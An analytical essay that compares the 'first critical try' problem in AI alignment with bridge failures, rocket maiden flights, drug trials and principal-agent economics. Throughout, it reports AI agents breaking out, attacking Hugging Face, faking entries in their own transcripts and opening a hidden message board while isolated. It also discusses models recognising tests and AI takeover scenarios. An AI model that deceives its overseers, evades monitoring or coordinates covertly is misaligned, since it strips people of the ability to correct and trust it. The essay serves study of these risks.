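Boilers, bridges and airliners all failed in ways that engineers could learn from. An explosion or crash killed people in one place, and everyone else could still respond. It was impossible to miss, and it left wreckage that investigators could study without being deliberately misled. The physics also stayed the same from one version to the next, so what engineers learned about fatigue from the Comet applied to every later airliner with a pressurised cabin.

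Current AI systems meet most of these conditions fairly well. Society has survived every failure so far. Most failures come to light, though sometimes late, as with the 2026 breakouts at OpenAI. Investigators of an AI incident have some advantages over Farnborough, because they can read a transcript of what the model did and run the same model again thousands of times. But they have more trouble finding causes in a model's training. The transcripts also aren't always reliable, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked entries in some of theirs.

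AI failures can also spread from one copy of a model to another. All Comets had the same weak windows, but a crack in one didn't cause cracks in the others. Copies of an AI model have the same faults, and they can also share ways to exploit a weakness, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

For much stronger systems, people dispute all of these conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to be hidden and final, while Barnett and colleagues expect many visible, survivable failures first. The boiler record gives Barnett and colleagues some support, because craftsmen made steamboats several times safer per mile while still badly confused about why boilers exploded. But the craftsmen could see which boilers had exploded, and we can't tell from the record how they would have done if the worst boilers had looked like the best ones.

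### Extending a method too far

People also disagree about whether lessons from one AI model apply to the next. Lessons from one bridge can fail on another even though the physics is the same. A wind force that designers could safely ignore on heavy decks destroyed the light deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

AI development looks a lot like the run of successes that Sibly and Walker described. Companies keep applying roughly the same training methods to more capable models, and each success makes them more confident about the next step. The inspector of the Dee bridge reasoned similarly. If a capable enough model behaves in a new way, such as recognising every test, methods that worked on all earlier models could fail even if nobody was careless.

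Even deliberate testing might miss a problem. Before the Passerelle Solferino in Paris opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose dangerous vibrations. It passed, but swayed on its opening day. People push slightly left and right in turn as they walk, so the sideways force repeats at half the frequency of their footfalls, and designers had not allowed for this. When the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Crowds had already made large road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but, as American Scientist recounts, footbridge engineers generally treated those cases as anomalies.

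One part of Sibly and Walker's explanation fits AI badly. They thought that engineers forgot the limits of their methods as one generation replaced another, but new AI models come out every few months, and many of the people who trained the last one also train the next. This continuity is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has yet worked out the limits of current alignment methods. Roebling, by contrast, knew why his bridges needed diagonal cables, and his successors could have read his reasons.

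Cable-stayed bridges are a better precedent for the engineering view. As builders made them steadily longer in the 1990s, the cables vibrated, and engineers added dampers without fully understanding the aerodynamics. Petroski worried that these repairs were making engineers overconfident, but the repairs had prevented any disaster by the time he wrote. Engineers had plenty of warning, with cables in one case swinging by as much as four feet, and they could test a damper on one cable and compare it with its neighbours before fitting the rest.

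## How often new rockets and spacecraft work the first time

Rocket engineers can fire an engine on a stand and shake a fuel tank in a laboratory, but the whole machine runs together for the first time when it leaves the ground. They can't try out a new design in service one part at a time, as bridge engineers did with their dampers. Landers are even harder to test, because nobody can reproduce a complete descent to Mars on Earth. When these machines fail, their builders usually survive and can try again, so no launch is a first critical try in the full sense. But launch records give a base rate for how often complicated things work the first time.

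The forum post *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* calls the problem a powerful outside-view argument, because software so rarely works on its first test. New rockets are a fairer comparison than untested software, since their builders test everything they can before launch.

### Maiden flights

Of 48 rocket families counted by Day (2006) in *Our rockets always blow up*, 25 had succeeded on their first orbital attempt, 2 had partly succeeded and 21 had failed. Day used the launch log kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell to check a claim many people made after SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed in March 2006. They said the crash was unsurprising because most new rockets fail on their first flight. Later counts of narrower periods include The Space Review's *First flight facts*, Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) and Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*.

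| Period | First flights that failed | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–2006 | 21 of 48 | 44% | Day |
| 1980–2002 | 14 of 29 | 48% | The Space Review |
| 2000–2013 | 3 of 10 | 30% | Seradata |
| 2010–early 2025 | 18 of 40 | 45% | Slingshot |

These counts define "new" and "failure" differently. McDowell, for example, scores each launch from 0 to 1 and, in JSR's *Launch Vehicle Statistics* (2012), counts a score of 0.75 or less as a failure, including launches that reach a usable but wrong orbit. Still, the counts show little sign that first flights have become safer, and the one low figure comes from only ten rockets. The failure rate for launches in general has fallen, from about 6% between 1980 and 2006 to about 3% in 2026, largely because a few mature rockets now make so many of the launches.

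A maker's experience matters more than the decade. In a review of first flights worldwide from 1980 to 2008, the FAA, which licenses American launches, found that makers that had never reached orbit failed 13 times out of 16, while those that had reached it failed 7 times out of 24. Even some of the early successes drew on earlier failures. Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, points out that more than a third of the successful rockets on Day's list came from missiles or rockets that had already flown. The Atlas B reached orbit on its first attempt, but the missile it was based on didn't fly successfully until its third try.

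Cross and Vesely (2018) used a broader class in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. They counted the first two flights of any new or significantly modified rocket from an experienced maker, and found 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 10%. A forecaster could therefore start from 10%, 29%, 45% or 81%, depending on which class they use.

The FAA has to make that choice because it must judge whether a rocket might fall on people. Its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, recommends splitting a class only when the groups have clearly different records. One example divides 67 early flights by new operators into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. In one group, 10 of 14 flights failed. In the other two, 4 of 27 and 5 of 26 failed, which is too similar to justify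 separating them. This is a sensible way to choose a reference class when each group contains a dozen or more cases, but we can't use it to decide whether superintelligence belongs with rockets or with bridges.

Recent first flights have also been mixed. Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, although its booster failed to land. Payload's *Q1 2025 global orbital launch attempts by country* (2025) calls the debut near-flawless. Two months later the German company Isar Aerospace launched its first rocket, Spectrum, which fell into the sea after about 30 seconds. By early December 2026, sixteen new rockets or new versions had made their first flights that year. Eight of the year's 286 orbital launches failed, so even if every failure was a debut, roughly half of the debuts worked.

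### What one success is worth

Reliability improves quickly after the first flight. Slingshot's figures for rockets introduced since 2010 are:

| Flight | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% |

Later flights succeed more often partly because engineers fix the faults they find, and partly because some makers fail and give up. According to The Space Review, these dropouts explain why novice companies do better on their third flights about as well as learning does. In its older data, new rockets took at least eight launches to become as reliable as the average rocket.

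Suppose a new rocket has flown once and succeeded. A simple Bayesian estimate of its chance of failing next time combines the record of its class with its own:

estimate = (w × class rate + failures) / (w + flights).

Here w is the number of flights that the class record counts for. If all rockets in the class were about equally reliable, w would be large, and one flight would reveal little. If some were excellent and others terrible, w would be small. Cross and Vesely give an example in which the estimate starts at 13.4%, falls to 7.0% after one success and reaches 1.3% after ten, which corresponds to a w of about 1. With Slingshot's class rate of 45% and a w of 1, the estimate after one success is

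(0.45 + 0) / (1 + 1) = 22.5%.

One success halves the estimated risk, and ten in a row would reduce it to about 4%.

Slingshot's list allows a rough check of the formula. Of 13 rockets that succeeded on their first flight and flew again, 2 failed the second time, or 15%. That is reasonably close to the formula's 22.5%, given the small sample. After a first failure, the formula gives (0.45 + 1) / 2, or about 73%, but only 5 of the 13 rockets that flew again after a first failure failed the second time, or 38%. The formula assumes that the rocket stays the same, but engineers had investigated the failures and changed the designs. They would not be able to make this kind of repair after failing a first critical try.

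A rocket's early successes can also be misleading. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan reached orbit on each of its first four flights, but on its fifth, in November 2026, it lost 40 Amazon internet satellites, according to Xinhua's *ULA's Vulcan rocket suffers in-flight anomaly on maiden Amazon Leo mission* (2026). CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026) describes this as the company's first outright failure. The company didn't immediately know the cause. But this was also the first Vulcan to fly with six boosters, so Cross and Vesely would count it as a new rocket. It is similarly unclear whether to count each AI model as new, because each release continues a series but is also the first of its kind.

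### Managers, engineers and the Shuttle

Rocket makers could estimate a new rocket's risk by combining the failure rates of its components, instead of using the record of similar rockets. The FAA warns that this has often produced estimates that were far too optimistic. In its example of a fictional rocket, the component analysis gives a failure probability below 5%, while the record of similar first launches suggests about 75%. A study for NASA by Williams, Ross and Nieberding suggests this happens because most past launch failures had their roots in human mistakes, which component statistics leave out.

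Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

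Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later recalculated the risk on the first flight, using what engineers had learned over the programme's 30 years, and put it at 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident safely would have been (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%. Those 24 safe flights were also weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight, at 95% confidence.

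### Landing on Mars and the Moon

Only a few countries and companies have tried to land on another world. Counting each one's first attempt separately gives:

| Destination | Attempt | Worked | Landed tipped over but partly worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, 1971–2021 | First | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mars, 1971–2021 | Later | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Moon, 2019–2025 | First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Moon, 2019–2025 | Later | 4 | 0 | 2 |

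The table leaves out craft that failed before they began to land, including Russia's Luna 25. The Soviet Union and Europe failed on their first attempts to land on Mars, while the United States and China succeeded. Both had already landed on the Moon, but so had the Soviet Union, so experience elsewhere helped but was not enough. Most of the later successful landings on Mars were American. India's lander crashed on the Moon in 2019, and India then designed its next lander around what could go wrong and landed it in 2023.

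A false signal from the landing legs probably caused the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Engineers had tested the legs before launch, but the signal didn't appear because they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly. After correcting the wiring, they repeated the part of the test that simulated touchdown, but not the part in which the legs unfolded. The fault didn't depend on Martian conditions, so repeating that part on Earth could have revealed it. NASA's investigators could only call the false signal the most likely cause, because the lander had no way to send data during its descent.

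### First attempts that worked

Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, but NASA had already practised almost every other part of the mission. Apollo 7 tested the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 took it around the Moon, and Apollo 9 tested the lander near Earth. Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Five robotic Surveyor craft had also landed safely on the Moon by then. Only the final descent, the landing and the takeoff were new to the crew, and Neil Armstrong still had to steer past a field of boulders with little fuel left. Three astronauts had died during the preparations, when a fire broke out in a ground test in 1967.

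The James Webb Space Telescope had no trial run in space. It was too big to launch unfolded, and it was going four times as far away as the Moon, where nobody could repair it. NASA identified 344 single points of failure, which are parts or steps whose failure could ruin the mission. If each had an independent 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work was 0.99³⁴⁴, or about 3%. For a 90% chance that all of them work, each can fail no more than about once in 3,300 times.

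Webb unfolded correctly in January 2022. It cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than first planned, partly because engineers kept finding problems in ground tests. In 2018, for instance, screws and washers came loose from its sunshield cover during a test. Webb's builders were able to delay the launch until they had fixed such faults, but AI companies that are racing each other have a strong reason to release their systems sooner.

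Nuclear physicists also succeeded on some first attempts. Fermi's reactor behaved as he had predicted, and the first atomic bomb exploded as intended in the Trinity test of July 1945. The physicists were much less sure how large the explosion would be. Their guesses in a betting pool ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the explosion was equivalent to a little over 20,000 tons. They had also correctly calculated beforehand that the bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere.

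In 1954, Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Its designers had expected about 6 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that feeds the explosion, but assumed that the more plentiful lithium-7 would do almost nothing. Fast neutrons made tritium from lithium-7 too. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

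Bravo's designers had far better theory to work with than AI developers do, and they had tested other hydrogen bombs, but they still missed an important reaction. A calculation's uncertainty estimate doesn't cover this kind of error, because the calculation omits the process that causes it.

### Carlsmith on critical tries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having to get something right the first time is worrying when failure is also reasonably likely. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but nobody worries about this because it almost certainly doesn't.

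Carlsmith then defines a critical try by what AIs could do if they chose to. They have a decisive strategic advantage if they could kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind | Who could take over | Chance of preventing the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from other AIs | People can prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough, and should try |
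| Coordination | A group of AIs able to act together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs that seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs that do so over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

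Each kind has its own first critical try. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about how to survive the crossing from "before" to "after". Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid some of these crossings and still build very capable AI. If no single AI becomes strong enough to defeat everyone else, nobody has to bet everything on one AI's goals.

A superintelligent hacker may be stoppable only by other superintelligent systems, which could join it in taking over if they could coordinate. Carlsmith suggests denying them private ways to communicate, though he expects this to be hard with highly superintelligent AIs. It can be hard even with much weaker ones. OpenAI's agents set up a message board when they were supposed to be isolated. AIs might also act at the same time without exchanging messages, if a war gave many of them an opportunity at once or the first to rebel encouraged others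 to join.

Carlsmith grants that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by working in safer settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one. He thinks the central worry about AI is that such settings may not teach developers enough. He treats this as a separate claim that needs its own argument, and he doesn't try to settle it.

Apollo 10 was a good rehearsal for the Moon landing because engineers knew which parts of the real landing it left out, and because the lander worked the same way whether or not it was going to land. AI developers can rehearse far more often, by running thousands of copies of a model through a simulated opportunity to seize power. But they lack a theory for working out which differences from the real situation matter, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave well only there. Running more such simulations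 would repeat the same error, as repeated tests with the wrongly wired sensors would have done.

One reader of Carlsmith's post adds that, without a huge effort, developers may fail to learn enough from safer settings even when they could. Mars Polar Lander's engineers, for example, had a suitable test but didn't repeat it. AI developers can at least check their own tests, as Anthropic did when it estimated how much of Claude Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

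## What drug trials catch and what they miss

Doctors can't work out in advance everything a new drug will do, because nobody designed the human body or fully understands it, whereas engineers choose every part of a rocket. Doctors rely on tests to find out whether the drug helps and whether it harms. AI developers are in much the same position with trained neural networks, and medicine has better records than most fields of how well such tests work.

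### From animals to approval

Researchers first try a candidate drug on cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow:

1. In Phase I, a small number of people, traditionally healthy volunteers, take the drug, mainly to see whether it is safe.
2. In Phase II, patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
3. In Phase III, researchers compare it with the best existing treatment. According to *When failure should be the option*, these trials usually have 300 to 3,000 patients or more, and regulators typically expect two successful ones.

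The company then sends all its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow sales.

Most candidates fail somewhere along the way. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives the share that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023 as 47.3% for Phase I, 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for the regulator's review. The chance of passing all four is

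0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 6.7%.

The same series gave 10.4% in 2014 and 7.9% for 2011–2020. Chancellor thinks this is partly because companies now look for signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak candidates sooner. IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates are now steady.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found a much higher rate of 13.8% for 2000–2015, ranging from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Most of the gap comes from the method. Trial records are incomplete, so Wong and colleagues traced each drug's path and assumed that any drug seen in Phase III had passed Phase II. When they applied the older method to the same data, they got 6.9%.

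The failure rate of more than 90% overstates how often interventions in poorly understood systems do harm, because most of these drugs did nothing worse than fail to help. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports an analysis of 174 candidates that failed after Phase I in 2013–2015 and had a stated reason for failing. Too little benefit accounted for 52% of the failures, safety for 24%, and business decisions for most of the rest.

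The drugs that didn't work had all looked promising at an earlier stage, so an alignment method that has been tried only on small models may also fail on larger ones. Harm that trials miss is found among the drugs that passed. The drugs that didn't work provide little evidence about it, and neither do the drugs that failed on safety, because the trials caught those.

### Harm after approval

*Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces the 2017 results of Downing and colleagues, who followed the 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. The FDA later acted on newly discovered risks in 71 of them, or 32%. For half of those 71, the first action came more than 4.2 years after approval. Only three treatments left the market for safety reasons. The other actions were 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label,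 and 59 safety announcements.

The FDA approves some cancer drugs early, on indirect evidence of benefit. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs, or 69%. They included routine additions to the warnings on a label, which Downing and colleagues left out of their 32%. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had an action of the kinds that Downing and colleagues counted, though the follow-up was shorter.

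Checking more closely for harm may also reveal more of it. Of the 13 cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have asked for those analyses because it already had safety concerns about those drugs.

Drugs are rarely removed from the market completely. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 78 drugs that the FDA had withdrawn since 1955, or about one a year. Manufacturers dropped another 88, often for commercial reasons.

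### What 3,000 patients can't show

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If half the patients had taken a placebo instead, the limit would rise to 1 in 500. The trial will often miss harms rarer than that, which can still injure many people if the drug is widely used.

| True rate of harm | Chance that none of 3,000 patients suffers it | Cases among 10 million users |
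|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |

These figures hold only if the trial includes the kind of people the drug would harm, the trial lasts long enough for the harm to appear, and doctors recognise it. Some of the worst failures in medicine happened because one of these conditions was not met, and a bigger trial of the same kind would have made little difference.

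Thalidomide is the best-known example. A German company sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before two doctors independently identified the cause in 1961. Brown (2009), in *New Insights into Thalidomide*, notes that the drug had seemed to have low toxicity in rodents. Most rats and mice are insensitive to its effect on embryos. In people, thalidomide attaches to a protein called cereblon and causes cells to destroy other proteins that a growing embryo needs. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes much of the difference between species to differences in cereblon. The drug damages embryos only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. A trial in adults who weren't pregnant could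 not have revealed this harm, however many people took part.

Guidelines now call for testing a drug's effects on reproduction in two species, usually including a non-rodent. Vargesson points out that nothing like the thalidomide disaster has happened since. But *Are animal models predictive for humans?* cites later experiments on about 10 strains of rats, 15 of mice, 11 breeds of rabbits and 8 species of primates, in which thalidomide caused birth defects only occasionally. Doctors may therefore deserve some of the credit, because they have become much more careful about prescribing in pregnancy.

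Researchers did test TGN1412 on monkeys, and the monkeys seemed fine. The drug was an antibody that strongly activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through the CD28 receptor. Mouse studies suggested that it would mainly multiply the T cells that calm the immune system. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received it at about the same time. Within minutes their immune systems began releasing large amounts of inflammatory signals, and according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials* all six were in intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

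It took scientists six years to work out why the animal tests had given no clear warning. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* points to a difference, unknown in 2006, between one type of T cell in monkeys and the same type in people. *TGN1412*, a review of the disaster, says the monkeys had released low levels of the same signals, and that this should have made researchers more cautious. The researchers had also done too few tests on human cells. Doctors could have spared five of the men, even without understanding any of this, by treating one man first and waiting a day.

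Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, caused heart attacks, but many of its users were already at risk of them. In a trial of 8,076 patients, whose results reached the FDA in 2000, 0.5% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks (roughly 20 people), compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen (roughly 4). *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the trial had no placebo group, so nobody could be sure whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protective. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that a later trial with a placebo group found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

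The rule of three doesn't help with a harm like this, because some patients have heart attacks without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would normally have one during a trial, and the drug raises that to 1.5%. With 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, researchers would expect about 22 heart attacks against 15. A trial of that size would find a statistically significant difference less than a quarter of the time, yet the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks per million users. If the drug instead gave 0.5% of patients a disease that almost nobody gets, the trial would produce seven or eight cases, which would stand out.

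Ordinary medical practice didn't expose the problem quickly either. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* says that doctors and patients report fewer than 10% of serious drug reactions, and that reporting systems are poor at detecting a rise in common conditions. The early trials had also largely left out people with heart disease, but *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 69% of older arthritis patients in Western Australia were also taking heart or circulation drugs. An AI model that made its users' decisions slightly worse would be similarly hard to catch, because people make plenty of bad decisions without it.

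### Only lab mice

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes) compares alignment research to studying human medicine by experimenting only on lab mice. When he wrote it, few AI systems could deceive or manipulate their overseers, so researchers could hardly study how to prevent this. Karnofsky expected the shortage to be temporary, but worried that by the time such systems existed, companies would already be copying them and using them for everything. His prediction has partly come true. OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records in 2026, so researchers no longer have to wait for deception to appear. But they still have no superintelligent system to study, only weaker ones.

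Karnofsky adds that medicine is in a better position, because each stage of drug testing predicts the next reasonably well. The record is less encouraging, since nearly three-quarters of the drug candidates that enter Phase II get no further. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that animal tests identify only 19% of serious harms to people, though several of them work for organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it. Filipova and colleagues also found that about 91% of candidates failed in the 2010s, about the same share as in the 1960s.

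Drug testing copes with poor predictions because the first human trials are small. If six volunteers fall ill, no one else is in danger, and doctors can stop the trial. AI developers can copy this with today's models by releasing them to a few users first. This approach would work for a superintelligence only if developers could keep the consequences of a failure equally small.

### Tests that a model can recognise

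A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, so the right test would have revealed thalidomide's harmful effects. But an AI model that detects it is being tested may behave well only until the test is over.

Karnofsky's example of a machine that behaved this way is the Volkswagen diesel engine. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that investigators caught this by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device operated. The equivalent road test for AI takeover would give a model a real chance to seize power, and nobody should run that test.

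Medicine has a milder version of the problem, since patients may report feeling better just because they know they've been treated. Researchers control for this by giving some patients an identical-looking placebo and telling nobody who got which. AI testers similarly need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use. They can get close for everyday work by reusing real requests, but a staged opportunity to take over the world would be much less convincing.

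### Advantages over medicine

AI developers can also make comparisons that doctors can't, because no patient can both take Vioxx and not take it. A developer can run the same model on the same request thousands of times and change one detail. If developers suspect a batch of training data, they can train one copy of the model with it and another without it, at least when the model is small enough for this to be affordable. A comparison like that would have quickly settled the argument about naproxen.

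Developers can also look inside the model, which Karnofsky calls "digital neuroscience" in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He puts the chance of a basic version that can detect deception or unintended aims at around 50/50 if AI that transforms the world is less than ten years away. Like Bowman's checks for misalignment, it would become less reliable if developers kept retraining models until they passed.

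Drug regulation is also an encouraging precedent, despite its failures. Of the 222 treatments that Downing and colleagues followed, 151 had no later safety action. The United States mostly escaped thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the FDA, refused to approve it despite pressure. She had seen reports of nerve damage in adults and was worried about its effects in pregnancy. She could block the drug without knowing about cereblon or proving that it caused birth defects, because she had the authority to say no until the company had better evidence.

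Some people want a similar authority for AI. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Senate in 2023 for an FDA-like safety review before companies release AI systems widely. Speed would be a difficulty, because AI companies now replace their models every few months, while Filipova and colleagues put the average time to develop a successful drug at more than 13 years.

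## How firms keep employees in line and bodies keep cells in line

A drug has no aims, so a regulator only has to find out what it does, but an employee has interests and can hide them. Companies still get useful work from thousands of employees at once, and a human body coordinates about 30 trillion cells whose distant ancestors lived as separate organisms. Some people conclude that working examples of alignment already exist, and that AI developers can copy them or at least find them somewhat reassuring.

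### Owners and managers

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the one who does it the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent has interests and information that the principal doesn't share. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided its cost into three parts: what the principal spends on supervision, what the agent spends on proving good faith, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes some decisions the principal wouldn't want. A sensible owner adds supervision only while it saves more than it costs, so even a well-run firm still has some loss.

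Their main example is an owner who runs a company and then sells shares in it. While she owns everything, a $100,000 office refit costs her $100,000. After she sells 90% of the shares, it costs her $10,000, so she may order it even if it is worth only $20,000 to her. Fraud works the same way. If a manager with 2% of the shares gains $1 million from a fraud that costs the company $20 million, her share of the loss is only $400,000.

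Owners can tie managers' and workers' pay only to results they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why firms often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to a bonus. A simplified version of their model shows the reason.

Suppose a worker divides effort between speed, s, and care, c. The firm can count finished jobs, so it pays a bonus b for each unit of effort on speed, but it can't measure care. The worker takes some pride in both and gets tired. He chooses s and c to make this as large as possible:

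(6 + b)s + 6c − ½(s² + c² + sc).

The sixes represent pride, and the last term is tiredness, which includes the way that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The best choice for the worker is

s = 4 + 4b/3 and c = 4 − 2b/3.

If the firm needs both speed and care, we can take the value of the work to be s × c.

| Bonus | Effort on speed | Effort on care | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
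| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps a little, not counting its cost, but a large one makes the worker put in 50% more effort and produce nothing of value. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, the worker doesn't mind how he splits his time, so even a tiny bonus makes him spend all of it on the measured task.

AI training also rewards what developers can score, and it searches intensively for behavior that scores well. But developers can't simply copy the fixed wage, which works because the worker arrives with some pride in the job. A model's equivalent of pride also has to come from training.

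### Windscreens and accounts

Paying for results can work very well when bad work is easy to trace. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. Its chief executive, quoted in the Harvard teaching case *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan), wondered what fitters did all day, since they seemed to spend only two and a half of their eight paid hours installing glass. In 1994 and 1995 the company switched from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what Lazear held constant, and a later version of the study put the rise at 44%. The increase came partly from the same people working faster and partly from the company attracting and keeping faster workers.

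Safelite avoided the problem in the model because it could, in effect, measure how carefully its fitters worked. A badly fitted windscreen usually becomes obvious, and the company knew who had fitted it and made him replace it in his own time.

Senior managers are harder to check, partly because they prepare the accounts that owners use to judge them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much of managers' fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, about a fifth of large American public companies had to find a new auditor. Journalists, investors and the new auditors examined those companies unusually closely. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden.

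By this method, only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The share of companies committing fraud is then

share caught ÷ chance of being caught,

so if about 3.3% of companies are caught, about 10% are committing fraud. Dyck and colleagues give a range of 7% to 14% in an average year. They regard this as a lower bound, since even close scrutiny misses some cases. On the other hand, the companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved intent. Earlier studies had found Andersen's clients no worse than other companies, which supports the key assumption.

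AI developers could use the same method without waiting for a scandal to provide a sample. If they examined a random tenth of their agents' work far more closely than the rest, the difference in the rate of misconduct found would show how much their ordinary monitoring misses.

Ordinary employees steal too. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, but this is professional opinion, not a measurement. A tip exposed the fraud in 43% of cases, and more than half of the tips came from other employees. The median loss was $324,000 when three or more people worked together, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone.

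Firms align their employees well enough to make a profit. Firms as an institution survive because one fraud rarely destroys a company, and when it does, the rest of the economy carries on.

### Whether smarter agents are worse

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this research should make people less worried about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems become extremely good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints. Doing well on these measures gradually stops giving people what they want, much as working faster doesn't mean working more carefully in the model. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control.

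Hanson replied that losses from delegation probably grow in proportion to what the agent produces. Someone who delegates twice as much may lose twice as much to the agent's self-interest, but still comes out ahead. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, unclear results and easy coordination among agents, but they haven't found that intelligence is one of them. They usually assume perfectly rational agents in their models, and still find modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off choosing cleverer advisers.

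A guardian's ability can protect a child king, but it makes a disloyal guardian more dangerous. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. His capable uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months, and Edward was never seen again. Henry III was nine when he became king in 1216, during a civil war. His loyal regent, William Marshal, was one of the most formidable soldiers in Europe. Marshal won the war, and Henry reigned for 56 years.

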